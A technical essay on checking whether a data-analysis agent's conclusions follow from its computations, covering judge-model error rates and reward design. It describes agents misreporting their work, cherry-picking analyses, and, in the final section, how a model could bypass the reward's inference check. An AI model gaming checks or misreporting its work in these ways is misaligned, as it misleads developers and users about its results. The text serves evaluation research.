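To illustrate the condition about contrary results, suppose A's rollout also divided the customers in the original table by contract. Of the 180 frequent callers on monthly contracts, 108 left (60%), compared with 92 of the 320 other monthly customers (about 29%). Of the 20 frequent callers on annual contracts, 2 left (10%), the same rate as among the 480 annual customers who seldom called. Frequent calling therefore seems to go with leaving only among monthly customers. Twenty customers are too few to be sure, so A doesn't have to withdraw its conclusion, but a manager would want to know about the difference.

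Support from a computation differs from logical validity because a new result can undermine a claim that looked secure, while a valid argument stays valid when premises are added. The grader must therefore consider every result in the rollout, including those the model doesn't mention in its conclusion. The judge in *VeriGraph* receives only the premises the model selected for each inference, so it cannot notice an omission at that step.

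### Warrants, from restatement to recommendation

Some claims go much further beyond the numbers than others, and each needs an assumption that the numbers don't contain. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such an assumption a *warrant*, a general rule that justifies moving from the evidence to the claim. People usually leave warrants unstated, and an argument often fails because its warrant is false or doesn't apply. The next table orders claims about support calls by how far they go beyond the numbers.

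| Type of claim | Example | Warrant it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "55% of frequent callers left." | The words mean the same as the table's labels |
| Comparison | "Support calls matter more than contract type." | The difference in rates is a suitable measure of what matters |
| Generalisation | "Frequent callers will leave at a higher rate next year." | Next year's customers will behave like last year's |
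| Causal claim | "Support calls drive customers away." | Frequent callers would have left no more often than other customers if they had not called |
| Recommendation | "The company should spend money on reducing calls." | Fewer calls would keep customers, at a cost below what those customers are worth |

A and B can name different factors without contradicting each other because they use different measures. Each conclusion follows from the table as long as it names its measure. If both left it out, they would appear to conflict, and each would depend on a warrant for using its measure that the manager's question doesn't supply.

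Generalising to another year depends on chance as well as on how similar the years are. The 37.5-point gap for support calls is exact as a description of last year. If the 1,000 customers are treated as a sample for prediction, a standard calculation gives that gap a 95% interval of about 30 to 45 points, and the gap for contract type an interval of about 25 to 35. The intervals overlap, so the ranking might well reverse in another year. A rollout that never computed these intervals can still be right about last year's ranking, but it has no basis for confidently predicting that the ranking will hold.

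A causal claim needs a reason to think that calling itself makes customers leave, and the study design sometimes supplies one. If the company had randomly chosen half its customers to receive a service that made calls unnecessary, and fewer of them had left, the causal claim would follow from comparing the two halves. The code and the table might look much the same as in an analysis without random assignment, so the check needs the context $K$ as well as the results.

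A recommendation also depends on costs and goals, which a data file seldom contains. It usually rests on a causal claim, but "Budget for losing about 250 customers again" needs only a forecast and a view about prudent budgeting. The order in the table is therefore only a rough guide to how much a claim assumes.

A grader has to decide which warrants a model may leave unstated. One workable rule is to allow those that the question or the study design supplies and those that any competent reader would grant, such as that "left" means the same in the sentence as in the table. For anything else, the model should either compute evidence or state the assumption. Jin and colleagues are stricter about causal claims. They instruct the judge to reject any causal or speculative interpretation that the premises don't support, and to accept an inference only when it is clearly justified.

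That strictness limits how useful a model can be, since a manager who asks what matters most for churn probably wants to do something about it, and comparisons alone are of limited use for that. The model can say more if it states its assumption. "If the calls themselves caused the extra departures, preventing them would have kept about 75 customers" follows from C's table, because it turns the doubtful warrant into an explicit condition that the reader can judge.

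### Hard cases

The check works better when each claim is graded separately. In C's answer, the statement that frequent callers left at a rate of 55% passes, and so does the choice of support calls, if C explains that it ranks factors by rate. Only the promised saving fails. A single verdict on the whole answer would either accept that unsupported promise or reject two sound claims.

A statement counts as a claim only if some possible computed result would have made it fail. "Monthly customers left more often than annual ones" meets this requirement, because the figures could have come out the other way. Suppose a rollout instead ends with "Several factors appear to play a role in churn, and contract type may be among them." No likely table would contradict this, so a check without this requirement would pass it every time. It should earn no credit for being supported.

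A cautious conclusion can be the best one available, and a grader can check it against the study design like any other. For example, "This table cannot show whether support calls cause customers to leave" is a specific claim about what the evidence can establish, and it would be false if the calls had been randomised. Some teams in the immigration study reached a conclusion of this kind.

A claim may follow from the computation and still not answer the question. For example, "The file contains 1,000 customers" is supported but does not help answer the manager's question. Liu and colleagues therefore require an agent to report the findings that the question calls for as well as support its main claims, a completeness requirement that the link check cannot replace.

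**A significant but tiny effect.** Suppose a company has two million customers, half of whom receive paper bills and half electronic ones. Of the customers with paper bills, 10.2% left, compared with 10.0% of those with electronic bills. With so many customers, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.000003, meaning that a gap at least this large would almost never arise by chance if the two groups had the same underlying rate. The model concludes that the type of bill is an important factor in churn.

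The test supports the conclusion that the difference is statistically significant, but not that it is important, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. The gap is 2,000 departures out of 202,000. That may matter to the company if each customer is worth a great deal, but the model's answer would have to include that reasoning and the value per customer to justify calling the difference important.

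A small p-value also doesn't establish a trend. One case in *SCIRIGOR* uses 313 computer models of prostate-cancer patients, grouped by tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the tumour looks. Scores for programmed cell death differ between the three groups, with a p-value of about 0.000003, but show no clear trend from the lowest grade to the highest. The conclusion "Cell death increases with tumour grade" would fail because the scores don't support that direction.

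**A correct sentence that the results don't support.** Liu and colleagues use a study of food-delivery workers to show how this can happen. The question is how the number of orders each worker completes changes with the day's highest temperature, especially at lunchtime in extreme heat. The input tables contain regression estimates on a logarithmic scale, each with the lower and upper limits of a 95% confidence interval. To obtain a percentage change from a day at 20 °C, the code must apply

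$$100\,(e^{x}-1)$$

to the estimate and to both limits. For lunchtimes on days above 40 °C, the correct result is an increase of 18.0%, with an interval from 12.6% to 23.6%.

Suppose that an agent converts the estimate but forgets to convert the limits of its interval. Its results file then contains an estimate of 18.0 and an interval from about 0.12 to 0.21, which doesn't include the estimate. The band in its chart is wrong in the same way. But its written conclusion gives the correct increase and interval, so answer matching would reward this rollout.

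The link check assesses the claims in the sentence separately. The 18.0% follows from the stored estimate, but the interval contradicts the stored one, so that claim fails on uncertainty. The claim fails even though it is true, because a reader who tried to verify the interval from the agent's output would find a different one, and the user may later use the file or the chart instead of the sentence.

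The verdict depends on how the agent labeled the limits. If it had labeled them as logarithmic, a reader could have applied the formula and obtained the interval in the sentence. The claim would then follow from the results, and the only fault would be the file's awkward format.

### Four properties that resemble the link

Whether a conclusion follows from the computation is a separate question from whether it is correct. D's conclusion follows from its results even though its table is wrong, and the delivery agent's interval is correct even though it doesn't follow from its computation.

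The link check examines a single rollout, whereas agreement between repeated samples is measured across several. Ten rollouts could all make C's mistake and agree perfectly, while A and B disagree and both pass the link check. The term *self-consistency* can obscure this difference. In work on language models, it commonly refers to sampling several answers and choosing the most frequent, but Liu and colleagues use it for agreement among the results, chart and claims of a single run.

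Following from a computation is more like being supported by a cited text. Checking a citation means looking for a passage that states or implies the claim. Jin and colleagues point out that such methods usually treat evidence as text, while a data analyst's evidence is a computation. Their example is the statement that third-quarter revenue grew 12.3% in a year. A document that contains the sentence would satisfy a citation check. To support it by computation, a model has to derive the figure from the transaction tables and leave a record that lets others repeat the calculation.

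The link also differs from the *faithfulness* of written reasoning, which is whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects the process that produced its answer. A model might settle on support calls because they are a common explanation for churn, and only then compute a table that happens to agree. Its conclusion would still follow from the table, just as a mathematical proof can be correct however its author found it. Liu and colleagues state that they score the files an agent submits and do not observe its hidden reasoning. A rollout that passes therefore has a defensible argument, but the check gives no evidence that the model reached its conclusion through that argument.

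### Follow-through marks in school examinations

Mathematics examiners have long had to grade correct reasoning from a wrong number. Many exam boards award *follow-through marks*, which credit a student for using an earlier incorrect answer correctly. Without them, a student who made one slip at the start of a long question could lose every mark that depended on it.

A question in the International Baccalaureate's specimen paper for higher-level mathematics is very close to a link check. A company has two models for predicting revenue from price and will choose the one that better fits three observations. The student calculates a total squared error for each, about 0.53 for model A and 0.17 for model B, and chooses model B. The marking scheme awards the final mark for "a correct deduction from their calculated values". A student who miscalculated and found a smaller error for model A would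 therefore earn that mark by choosing model A, not model B.

Follow-through normally earns only part of the credit. *Notes and guidance* (2024), written for teachers by the English examining board AQA, includes a three-mark question that requires students to form a matrix and multiply it by another. A student who forms the wrong matrix but multiplies it correctly gets two marks. The board says that follow-through normally cannot earn full marks within a single question part, and that examiners may apply it only where the marking scheme provides for it. In another example, a student expands a bracket wrongly and gets −30 instead of −29. The answer follows from the student's own equation, but the scheme does not provide for follow-through, so the student gets a mark for method and none for the answer.

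Other boards also leave the decision to the marking scheme for each question. Cambridge International's *FAQs for IGCSE Mathematics 0580 0980* lists follow-through marks alongside the labels "correct answer only" and "not from wrong working". QCAA's *IA3* (2026), a sample marking scheme from the curriculum authority in Queensland, Australia, allows follow-through at some steps.

Several of the limits would make sense for data analysis too. The International Baccalaureate (IB) withholds the mark for a final answer when the error leads to an impossible value, such as a probability above 1. A grader could refuse to credit a conclusion drawn from a churn rate of 140%, since the model should have detected a problem. IB examiners can also award fewer marks if the mistake has made the question much simpler. The Scottish Qualifications Authority's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) similarly gives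 credit after an error only when the remaining work is about as difficult as it would have been without the error. An analyst whose faulty filter removes every annual customer has no comparison left to make, and deserves little credit for correctly concluding that all the remaining departures came from monthly contracts.

SQA also restricts follow-through in questions that begin "Show that", where the student knows the required result in advance. Unless the scheme specifies otherwise, a student who reaches the result from an earlier error cannot earn the last mark. SQA also warns that a correct answer does not necessarily earn all the marks, and the delivery agent's sentence is a similar case.

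The school precedent supports giving separate credit for the step from result to conclusion, but examiners have a worked solution, which a grader of open-ended analysis lacks. With it, they can usually see where the first error occurred and how much of the later work depends on it. Examiners also award marks for the earlier steps, so a student who reasons well from a wrong number still scores less than one who gets the number right.

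## How programs and judge models check the step from result to conclusion

In training, the check that a conclusion follows from the result has to run on every rollout. Developers can split this check between ordinary programs, which are fast and exact but need claims in a fixed form, and judge models, which can assess any sentence but make mistakes.

### The procedure

A complete check of one rollout can run in six steps.

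1. Split. A model rewrites the conclusion as a list of separate claims, each of which makes sense on its own.
2. Trace. For each number in a claim, a program finds the computed value it came from, with its label and unit.
3. Rerun. The program runs the saved code again on the same data and confirms that it produces those values.
4. Compute. The program tests comparisons such as "higher than" and repeats any arithmetic that the conclusion adds.
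5. Judge. For whatever the program can't settle, a judge model receives the question, the results and the claim, and decides whether the claim follows.
6. Combine. The program merges the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

Answers A and C start from the same churn table. Suppose both say that they rank factors by the difference in rates.

| Claim | Program | Judge model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
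| A: Frequent callers left at a rate 37.5 points higher than other customers | 55 − 17.5 = 37.5 | Not needed | Supported |
| A: Monthly customers left at a rate 30 points higher than annual ones | 40 − 10 = 30 | Not needed | Supported |
| A: By this measure, support calls matter most | 37.5 > 30 | The measure suits the question | Supported |
| C: 55% of frequent callers left | 110 / 200 = 55% | Not needed | Supported |
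| C: By difference in rates, support calls matter most | 37.5 > 30 | The measure suits the question | Supported |
| C: Preventing the calls would save 75 customers | 110 − 0.175 × 200 = 75 | Nothing shows that calls cause departures | Not supported |

The program finds no error in the last claim because 75 is calculated correctly. A checker that only traced numbers would pass C, so the judge model is needed to reject the causal reading.

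The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to take the share of claims that pass, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) does:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{checkable claims that the saved evidence supports}}{\text{all checkable claims in the answer}}.$$

A scores 1 and C scores 2/3. If an answer has no checkable claims, the formula divides by zero, and the paper recommends reporting that there were no checkable claims instead of awarding a perfect score. Under a stricter rule, an answer passes only if every claim passes, so A scores 1 and C scores 0.

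The share depends on how the first step divides the text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models extracted factual claims from articles. GPT-4o found 22.4 per article on average, and Gemma-27b found 14.0. If C's answer also listed the three other rates in the table, and the splitter counted each as a claim, C's score would rise from 2/3 to 5/6 even though its faulty promise had not changed. A developer who scores by the share should at least use the same splitter for every rollout in a group. The stricter rule avoids this problem but is more sensitive to a single wrong verdict.

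### Numbers and comparisons

Tracing numbers catches a common mistake. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports on 77,272 claims in memos by four AI agents. The checks refuted only 1.2% to 1.8% of each agent's claims, but wrong figures accounted for 61% of the refuted claims from Codex, 79% of those from Claude and 88% of those from DeepSeek. A program with access to the right figures could find most of these wrong figures without a judge model.

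A program has to check how the numbers in a claim relate, as well as whether they appear in the evidence. *Replayable Financial Agents* gives the example of a claim that an account exceeded its limit. The evidence may contain both the balance and the limit even if the balance is below the limit, so the program needs to check that the two figures share a unit and a date, then compare them.

To do this, the program needs the claim in a form it can execute. Researchers have worked on this since at least TabFact, a 2020 data set of claims about tables. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses TabFact in an experiment where a model turns each claim into a short query, with operations such as "equal" and "greater", and then gives the result of running it. A's third claim would become greater{37.5; 30}, which is true. The comparison is exact, but a model usually writes the query and may pick the wrong row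 or measure, in which case the program checks a different claim.

Programs are also better suited than judge models to checking units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) describes a manual review of three older judge models that compared mathematical answers with stored ones. Gemma-2-27b had a false-positive rate of 15% and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had a false-negative rate of 10% and no false positives. Every error by these two models involved units, and a few lines of conversion code could have handled the units correctly.

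Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported values. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 research projects by AI agents, each with a written report and its code. Their system first compares the report's claims with the code, then runs the experiments, making only minor repairs such as correcting a file path. The researchers' manual audit found that 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers, but that in eight of these the code did not match the report's claims. One audited report credited an improvement to one technique when the code used another. Reading the code caught seven of the eight mismatches, while rerunning it alone would have caught none.

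Answer D would also pass a rerun, because its code would produce the same faulty table again. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research results, describes the same limit for statistical software in general. The software can determine the estimates and tests for a given data set and model, but not whether these are the data, model and test that the author described.

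A failed rerun doesn't always count against the claim. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66 because the file meant to hold the trained model contained a web page, and only part of the pipeline could run. Shen and colleagues' system labelled this case "blocked" instead of "mismatched". A training system needs a similar category, or it will penalize rollouts for broken files and expired links.

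### Claims that a prover can settle

Conclusions that follow strictly from stated premises can be checked by a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of a formal logic. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean 4 to train models on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model gets some facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It must write a separate argument for each answer before choosing one. The arguments for "true" and "false" can include a formal proof, which Lean checks.

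Besides a reward for the final answer and its format, each argument $r$ earns its own:

$$R_r=\lambda_p R_{\text{path}}+\lambda_v R_{\text{ver}}+\lambda_c R_{\text{cons}}.$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each term. $R_{\text{path}}$ is 1 if the argument's verdict agrees with the stored label. $R_{\text{ver}}$ is 1 if Lean accepts the proof, and the argument for "unknown" has no such term. $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the argument's verdict agrees with both the final answer and the outcome of the proof. Suppose the correct answer is "true" and the model answers "true", but Lean rejects its proof. The argument for "true" then gets 1 for its verdict, 0 for the proof, and 0 for consistency because its verdict disagrees with the outcome of the proof.

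*VeriLogic* still depends on reference answers (often called gold labels) for both the final answer and $R_{\text{path}}$. The proof and consistency terms don't use them, so a developer could in principle apply those two terms where no reference answer exists, but the experiments did not test this.

The results also suggest that the separate rewards have a modest effect. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, translating the puzzles into Lean's language raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 80.7% to 90.0% before any training. Ordinary training on final answers and format raised it to 92.7%, and adding the separate rewards raised it to 93.7%. Much of the apparent benefit of training had little to do with the reward, since a control run with random rewards reached 91.9%. Letting the model repair rejected proofs when answering brought the full system to 96.5%. Accuracy fell to 72.8%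 when the researchers swapped the rewards for "true" and "false", so attaching the rewards to the right argument clearly mattered.

A rejected proof shows only that one attempt failed, so two failures don't establish that the answer is "unknown". An accepted proof shows that the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but the translation into those premises may be wrong. This second limit is serious for data analysis, because a prover could confirm C's promised saving if someone added the missing causal assumption as a premise, even though the table doesn't support it. Provers are useful for arithmetic, rankings and definitions, but someone still has to approve the premises.

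### Scope, strength and causal wording

Judge models check claims that depend on wording, such as whether a sentence covers too many people, sounds too certain or implies a cause. A task in *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds test questions from public documents, illustrates the division between the two kinds of check. The bank SouthState increased its allowance for credit losses, the money set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay, by 33% in six months. A program can confirm that total loans grew by 39% in the same period, so the allowance fell from 1.37% of loans to 1.31%. A judge must then recognise that an answer goes beyond these figures if it calls the increase a sign of riskier loans. Unsupported facts or inferences appeared in 85.9% of the failed answers to the finance tasks in *VADE*.

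A judge may also have to decide whether a correct statistic is a fair summary. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, built a system that tests this with charts. For each finding, the system identifies a possible reason the interpretation is too broad, such as an extreme value, and draws a chart to check for it. GPT-5.1 then compares the chart with the finding and decides whether to retain, qualify or reconsider the interpretation.

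In data on passenger cars, the correlation between horsepower and sales was −0.34. The chart showed a Dodge Viper, with about 450 horsepower and low sales, far from the other cars, which were loosely scattered with no clear line. The system kept the figure but warned that it might depend heavily on one car. A number-tracing program would have passed the original claim. Recomputing the correlation without the Viper would have shown how much the correlation depended on it, but this system cannot run a new calculation in response to a chart.

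Fu and colleagues evaluated the system by having GPT-5.1 grade 87 complete reports. Of these, 87.4% received top marks for factual and visual consistency, and 52.9% received top marks for mentioning important weaknesses in the data. Because GPT-5.1 also interprets the charts and writes the reports, the researchers caution that shared preferences or correlated errors may inflate these scores. If a model misreads ten charts in a hundred, a judge that independently misses a tenth of those errors leaves about one uncaught, while a judge that misreads the same charts in the same way leaves all ten. A judge from another developer probably shares fewer of the model's mistakes, but models trained on similar text may still have some in common.

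### How often judge models are wrong

Judges can accept bad claims or reject good ones, and an overall accuracy figure can hide a large difference between the two error rates. In *VADE*, two judge models grade each answer against a list of required items and forbidden errors, and a third settles disagreements. On 60 answers that human reviewers also graded, the models' final verdicts matched the reviewers' on 96.7% of items. But the judges passed 13 of the 51 items that reviewers failed (about 25%), and failed only 8 of the 581 that reviewers passed (1.4%).

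Overall agreement was high mainly because most items were correct. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the reviewers 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, and the *VADE* counts give about 0.77. The correction can be large. In *EJAI* (2026), which tested judges on 185 claims about data centres and environmental justice, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its kappa was 0.20, compared with 0.34 between people. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the claims are sound, so both error rates are more informative than either summary.

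Three other studies give enough detail to estimate both rates. Moussa and colleagues compared a GPT-5.2 judge with one of the researchers on 52 outputs from data-driven science tasks. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested several judges on claims from AI search systems. The rates for Shen and colleagues' system are derived from its published accuracy and recall. They apply to whole projects and cover only the step that reads the code.

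| Study | What the judge checked | Bad cases accepted | Good cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Lyu and colleagues | Items in financial analyses | 13 of 51 (25%) | 8 of 581 (1.4%) |
| Moussa and colleagues | Outputs of scientific data tasks | None of about 21 | 4 of about 31 (13%) |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, GPT-5.2 against one annotator | Claims by search systems | 1 of 46 (2%) | 3 to 5 of 55 (5–9%) |
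| Shen and colleagues | Whether code matches a research report | 5 of 28 (18%) | 16 of 68 (24%) |

These samples are small, and finding no wrongly accepted output among 21 is compatible with a true rate above 10%. The tasks also differ, and none tests only the step from result to conclusion. The judges in *VADE* eventually see the expected values, which should make their work easier, and the search study uses evidence other than tables. Still, some judges in the table accept too much and others reject too much, so a developer has to measure both error rates for the particular judge and task.

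Models make mistakes even when the evidence is a single table. *SciClaimEval* (2026) pairs claims from scientific papers with the original table and with a copy that has some cell values changed. The model o4-mini achieved an average F1 of 83.4, but judged both versions correctly for only 68.3% of pairs. *Table-Text Alignment* (2025) found that models often gave the right verdict but failed to identify the cells that justified it. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models struggle with precise reasoning over tables. Newer models may do better, but asking a judge to name the cells it used takes little extra work, and a program can then look them up.

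People disagree with each other, which also limits how often a judge model can agree with them. Two annotators in the search study agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. In *SciVer* (2025), which tests claims against the text, tables and charts of papers, two experts averaged 93.8% on 40 claims.

Evidence about how well judges work is weakest for the kinds of claims where they are most needed. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) studies claims that overstate or overgeneralise a scientific paper, and tests separately whether the model reaches the expert's verdict and whether it identifies the same flaw. Every claim in that data set is false or misleading, so a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect verdict score. To test how a judge handles causal wording, a developer needs matched examples, such as C's claim that 75 customers would be saved, made once after an ordinary survey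 and once after an experiment that prevented calls at random.

### What the judge is shown

A judge that receives only the final answer can assess whether it sounds plausible, but not whether the rollout supports it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports by coding agents on their own work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. One agent said it had built a list with infinite scrolling, but the saved code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button, which nothing in the report revealed. The paper's detector, which checks claims against the saved work, reached an F1 of 88.9 on unfaithful claims, compared with 67.9 for a baseline.

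Code is most useful together with its output. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight models as judges of whether code was correct. The most common reason they wrongly approved code was that they missed a bug, which accounted for 37% of these cases. In *MUSE* (2026), a system for supervising data-science agents, the checker can inspect the session's files and write small tests of its own, but must not change the original outputs. It must cite the files it used, and it may return the verdict "inconclusive". *SciVer* instead instructs models to treat a claim as incorrect if evidence is missing or ambiguous. For training, an "inconclusive" verdict is usually better, because the developer can then decide whether the claim or the saved record was at fault.

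The full execution record also contains analyses the model abandoned. If a rollout tried six definitions of churn and reported the only one that ranked support calls first, the final table would look fine, and only the record would show the other five. But a judge may overlook one important line in hundreds of pages of output, so it helps if a program first selects the results connected to each claim and lists the abandoned analyses separately.

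More information can also bias the judge. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores how well an agent conducted an investigation. The judge receives the agent's actions, outputs, errors and rejected attempts, but not its identity, its private reasoning or whether its submission matched the hidden correct outcome. A judge given the outcome might accept weak evidence for a correct answer, and its score would partly repeat the outcome score. Private reasoning can be persuasive without adding evidence, and judges are sensitive to wording.

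In *Apodex Discovery*, one model proposes a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each item on a checklist and quotes the steps that justify it. A second model must make the strongest case for a different score, and a third settles any remaining disagreement. The system also checks every quotation against the log, so a judge can't rely on text that isn't there. One checklist item is whether claims are supported by evidence. In a task about unpredictable software, for example, an agent gets 0 on this item if a key conclusion has no supporting test result, and 2 if every important claim traces to a specific output and the agent states what it didn't test.

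Across 409 rollouts, these blind scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the hidden outcomes, ranging from 0.24 for designing virus shells to 0.65 for training and running language models. The record alone evidently gives the judge some useful information. The correlation doesn't measure how often the judge is right about individual claims, because the scores also cover things like tool use and error correction.

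In *VADE*'s finance tasks, which have reference answers, the judge first reads the agent's answer and search record and writes a preliminary audit. Only then does it receive the reference answer and the grading list. A developer who wants to check the step from result to conclusion can stop after the preliminary audit. For that check, the judge needs the question, the origin of the data, the code, the outputs and the stated conclusion, but no reference answer.

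### How errors add up

A small error rate for each claim becomes a larger one for a whole answer. If a judge is right about each claim with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it is right about all $n$ claims with probability $p^n$. With five claims and 95% accuracy,

$$0.95^5\approx 0.77.$$

With ten claims the figure falls to about 60%. To get all five verdicts right 95% of the time, the judge would need to be about 99% accurate on each.

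In the system built by Shen and colleagues, the reading of the code agreed with the manual audit for 78.1% of projects, and the rerun agreed with it for 90.6%. Both agreed with it for 70.8%, the share expected if their errors were independent.

In *VADE*, verdicts agreed with reviewers on 96.7% of items but only 81.7% of whole answers. Answers averaged about 10.5 items, so if errors were independent, the verdicts would match the reviewers' on every item in only about 70% of answers. Agreement on whole answers was higher than that probably because errors cluster in a few difficult answers, and because a mistaken verdict on one item doesn't change the verdict on the answer if another item fails anyway.

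If every claim in an answer had to pass, and the error rates from *VADE* applied to five independent claims, a fully sound answer would pass about 93% of the time. An answer like C's, with four sound claims and one bad one, would pass about 24% of the time.

Asking several judges helps if they make different mistakes. With three independent judges, each right 95% of the time, the majority is right on one claim about 99.3% of the time and on all five about 96% of the time. Three calls to the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the gain is smaller. Programs can also help by reducing the number of claims a judge has to check. If exact checks settle three of the five, the chance of getting all five right with a single judge rises from 77% to about 90%, provided that the model that split the conclusion and wrote the queries understood the claims correctly.

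## How the check is built into a training reward

To train a model with the link check, a developer has to combine the verdicts on separate claims into one number for each rollout. VeriGraph, the data-analysis agent that Jin and colleagues published in June 2026, makes this easier by having the model record its claims as it works, so a judge can grade the steps between them. Most other rewards for data-analysis agents measure something else, such as agreement with a stored answer or the quality of database queries.

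### The evidence graph

As VeriGraph's model works, the surrounding program builds an *evidence graph*, a network of arrows leading from the data files to the final answer. Some points in the network are data (files and variables) and the others are claims (sentences). The arrows never form a loop, because a new item can depend only on items that already exist. The graph grows in three ways:

- **Tracing** is automatic. After each piece of code runs, the program compares the variables in memory with those that were there before. It also parses the code to find out which variables went into each new one.
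- **Bind** ties a claim to computed values. The model writes a sentence with gaps, such as "{share} of frequent callers left", and names a variable for each gap. The program fills in the values, and it rejects a sentence that has no gaps.
- **Infer** derives a claim from earlier ones. The model lists its premises, states a conclusion and gives a reason. The program rejects any premise that is not already a claim in the graph.

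The model finishes by submitting one or more claims as its answer. The program then follows the arrows backwards from those claims and keeps only the part of the graph that led to them.

In one worked example, the question is which of three warehouses a company should restock first. The first three columns of numbers come from the data file, and the model's code computes the last two.

| Warehouse | Stock | Daily demand | Days until delivery | Days of stock left | Days without stock |
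|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 200 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 90 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The model binds three claims: the first warehouse will run out in four days, this is two days before its delivery, and no other warehouse will run out. It then uses a single inference from these claims to recommend restocking the first warehouse. Anyone who doubts the recommendation can check the specific step they question, whether that is a division, the wording of a claim or the inference.

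The software is simpler than this description suggests. It stores the original files, the code in the order it ran, and the values that the model bound to claims, but not the arrows between variables. To recover an intermediate result, someone reruns the code up to that point. Jin and colleagues chose this design because an accurate map of every variable would have to imitate how Python's data libraries behave, including when they change a table in place.

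Recording findings as claims also helps the model keep track of them. At each turn, it receives only its five most recent code outputs in full, together with a list of up to 30 recent claims, so a result it never recorded as a claim soon drops out of its input.

### The three terms of the reward

In the main text of the paper, the reward for a rollout is a plain sum:

$$R=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t+\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}v_i+\frac{s}{3}.$$

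The first term is the share of the rollout's $T$ actions whose code ran without an error ($e_t$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise). The second is the average verdict over the set of inferences $I$, where $v_i$ is +1 for a sound inference and −0.5 for an unsound one. It is zero if the rollout contains no inferences. The third is a judge's mark $s$ for the submitted claims, from 0 to 3, and it is zero if the model submits nothing. No term rewards binding, because the program already prevents a claim from being bound to a variable that doesn't exist.

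The second term is the link check. For every inference, the judge model GPT-4o-mini receives the question, the premises, the conclusion and the stated reason. It is instructed to ignore whether the final answer is correct, so a rollout can lose reward for an unsupported step even if it reaches the right answer. Rollouts usually contain at most ten inferences, and Jin and colleagues report that the whole reward costs about 1.3 times as much as scoring final answers alone.

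For the third term, GPT-4o-mini judges the claims using one of two prompts. If the question has a reference answer, it judges how accurately and completely the claims reproduce that answer and whether they invent anything. About 3,700 of the 12,000 training questions are open-ended and have no reference answer. For these, it uses a prompt that includes the phrase "no predefined correct answer" and judges relevance, depth and logical soundness. GPT-4o-mini also receives a summary of the rollout, with at most six messages of 280 characters each, to help it check whether the claims match what happened.

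This second prompt makes the reward usable for a question like "what matters most for churn?" Relevant and logical claims that mostly state the obvious get 2 out of 3, and full marks require "deep analytical perspectives". A model can try to get the third mark by doing more analysis or by interpreting the same table more boldly. The inference verdicts are meant to keep it from gaining reward through bold interpretations that the analysis doesn't support.

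How well they do so depends on the weights, and the appendix describes a different formula from the one in the main text:

$$R=0.40\,P+0.15\,I+0.35\,O,$$

where $P$, $I$ and $O$ are the three terms in the same order. An unsound inference scores −1 here instead of −0.5. There are also penalties for submitting nothing and for very long responses, and the program cuts off the total at −0.3 and 0.8. The weights add up to 0.90, so the upper limit affects the best rollouts. Suppose that all the code runs, the judge gives full marks, and the rollout contains three inferences. If all three are sound, the total is 0.90, which the program reduces to 0.80. If one is unsound, the average verdict is 1/3 and the total is

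$$0.40+0.15\times\tfrac13+0.35=0.80.$$

The two rollouts earn the same reward. In an otherwise perfect rollout, one bad inference in three costs nothing.

### Scoring answers A to D as a group

The four answers to the churn question show what such a reward changes. Suppose all their code runs, each answer contains one inference, and the judge gives A, B and D full marks and C one mark out of three. The table uses the formula from the main text and standardises the totals within the group, as in GRPO.

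| Answer | Code that ran | Inference | Judge's mark | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: support calls, by rate | 1 | +1 | 3/3 | 3.00 | +0.58 |
| B: contract type, by number of departures | 1 | +1 | 3/3 | 3.00 | +0.58 |
| C: support calls, with a promised saving | 1 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 0.83 | −1.73 |
| D: support calls, from a faulty count | 1 | +1 | 3/3 | 3.00 | +0.58 |

Under hash matching with "contract type" as the stored answer, B would have an advantage of +1.73 and the other three would each have −0.58, so training would discourage A's sound analysis as much as C's unsupported promise. The new reward treats A and B alike, whichever factor the developer favours, and singles out C.

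It also rewards D, which could realistically get full marks because neither judge call is likely to reveal the fault. The judge of the inference receives D's claims but not its code. The judge of the final answer receives a summary of at most 1,680 characters, which could easily omit the line that counts calls made to cancel.

The model could also avoid the inference verdict on C by binding the sentence "Preventing the calls would save 75 customers" directly to the variable that holds 75. The program would accept this because it checks only where the number came from. C's inference term would then be 0, its total would rise to 1.33, and only the judge of the final answer could still reject the claim. C would still rank last in this group, but by a smaller margin.

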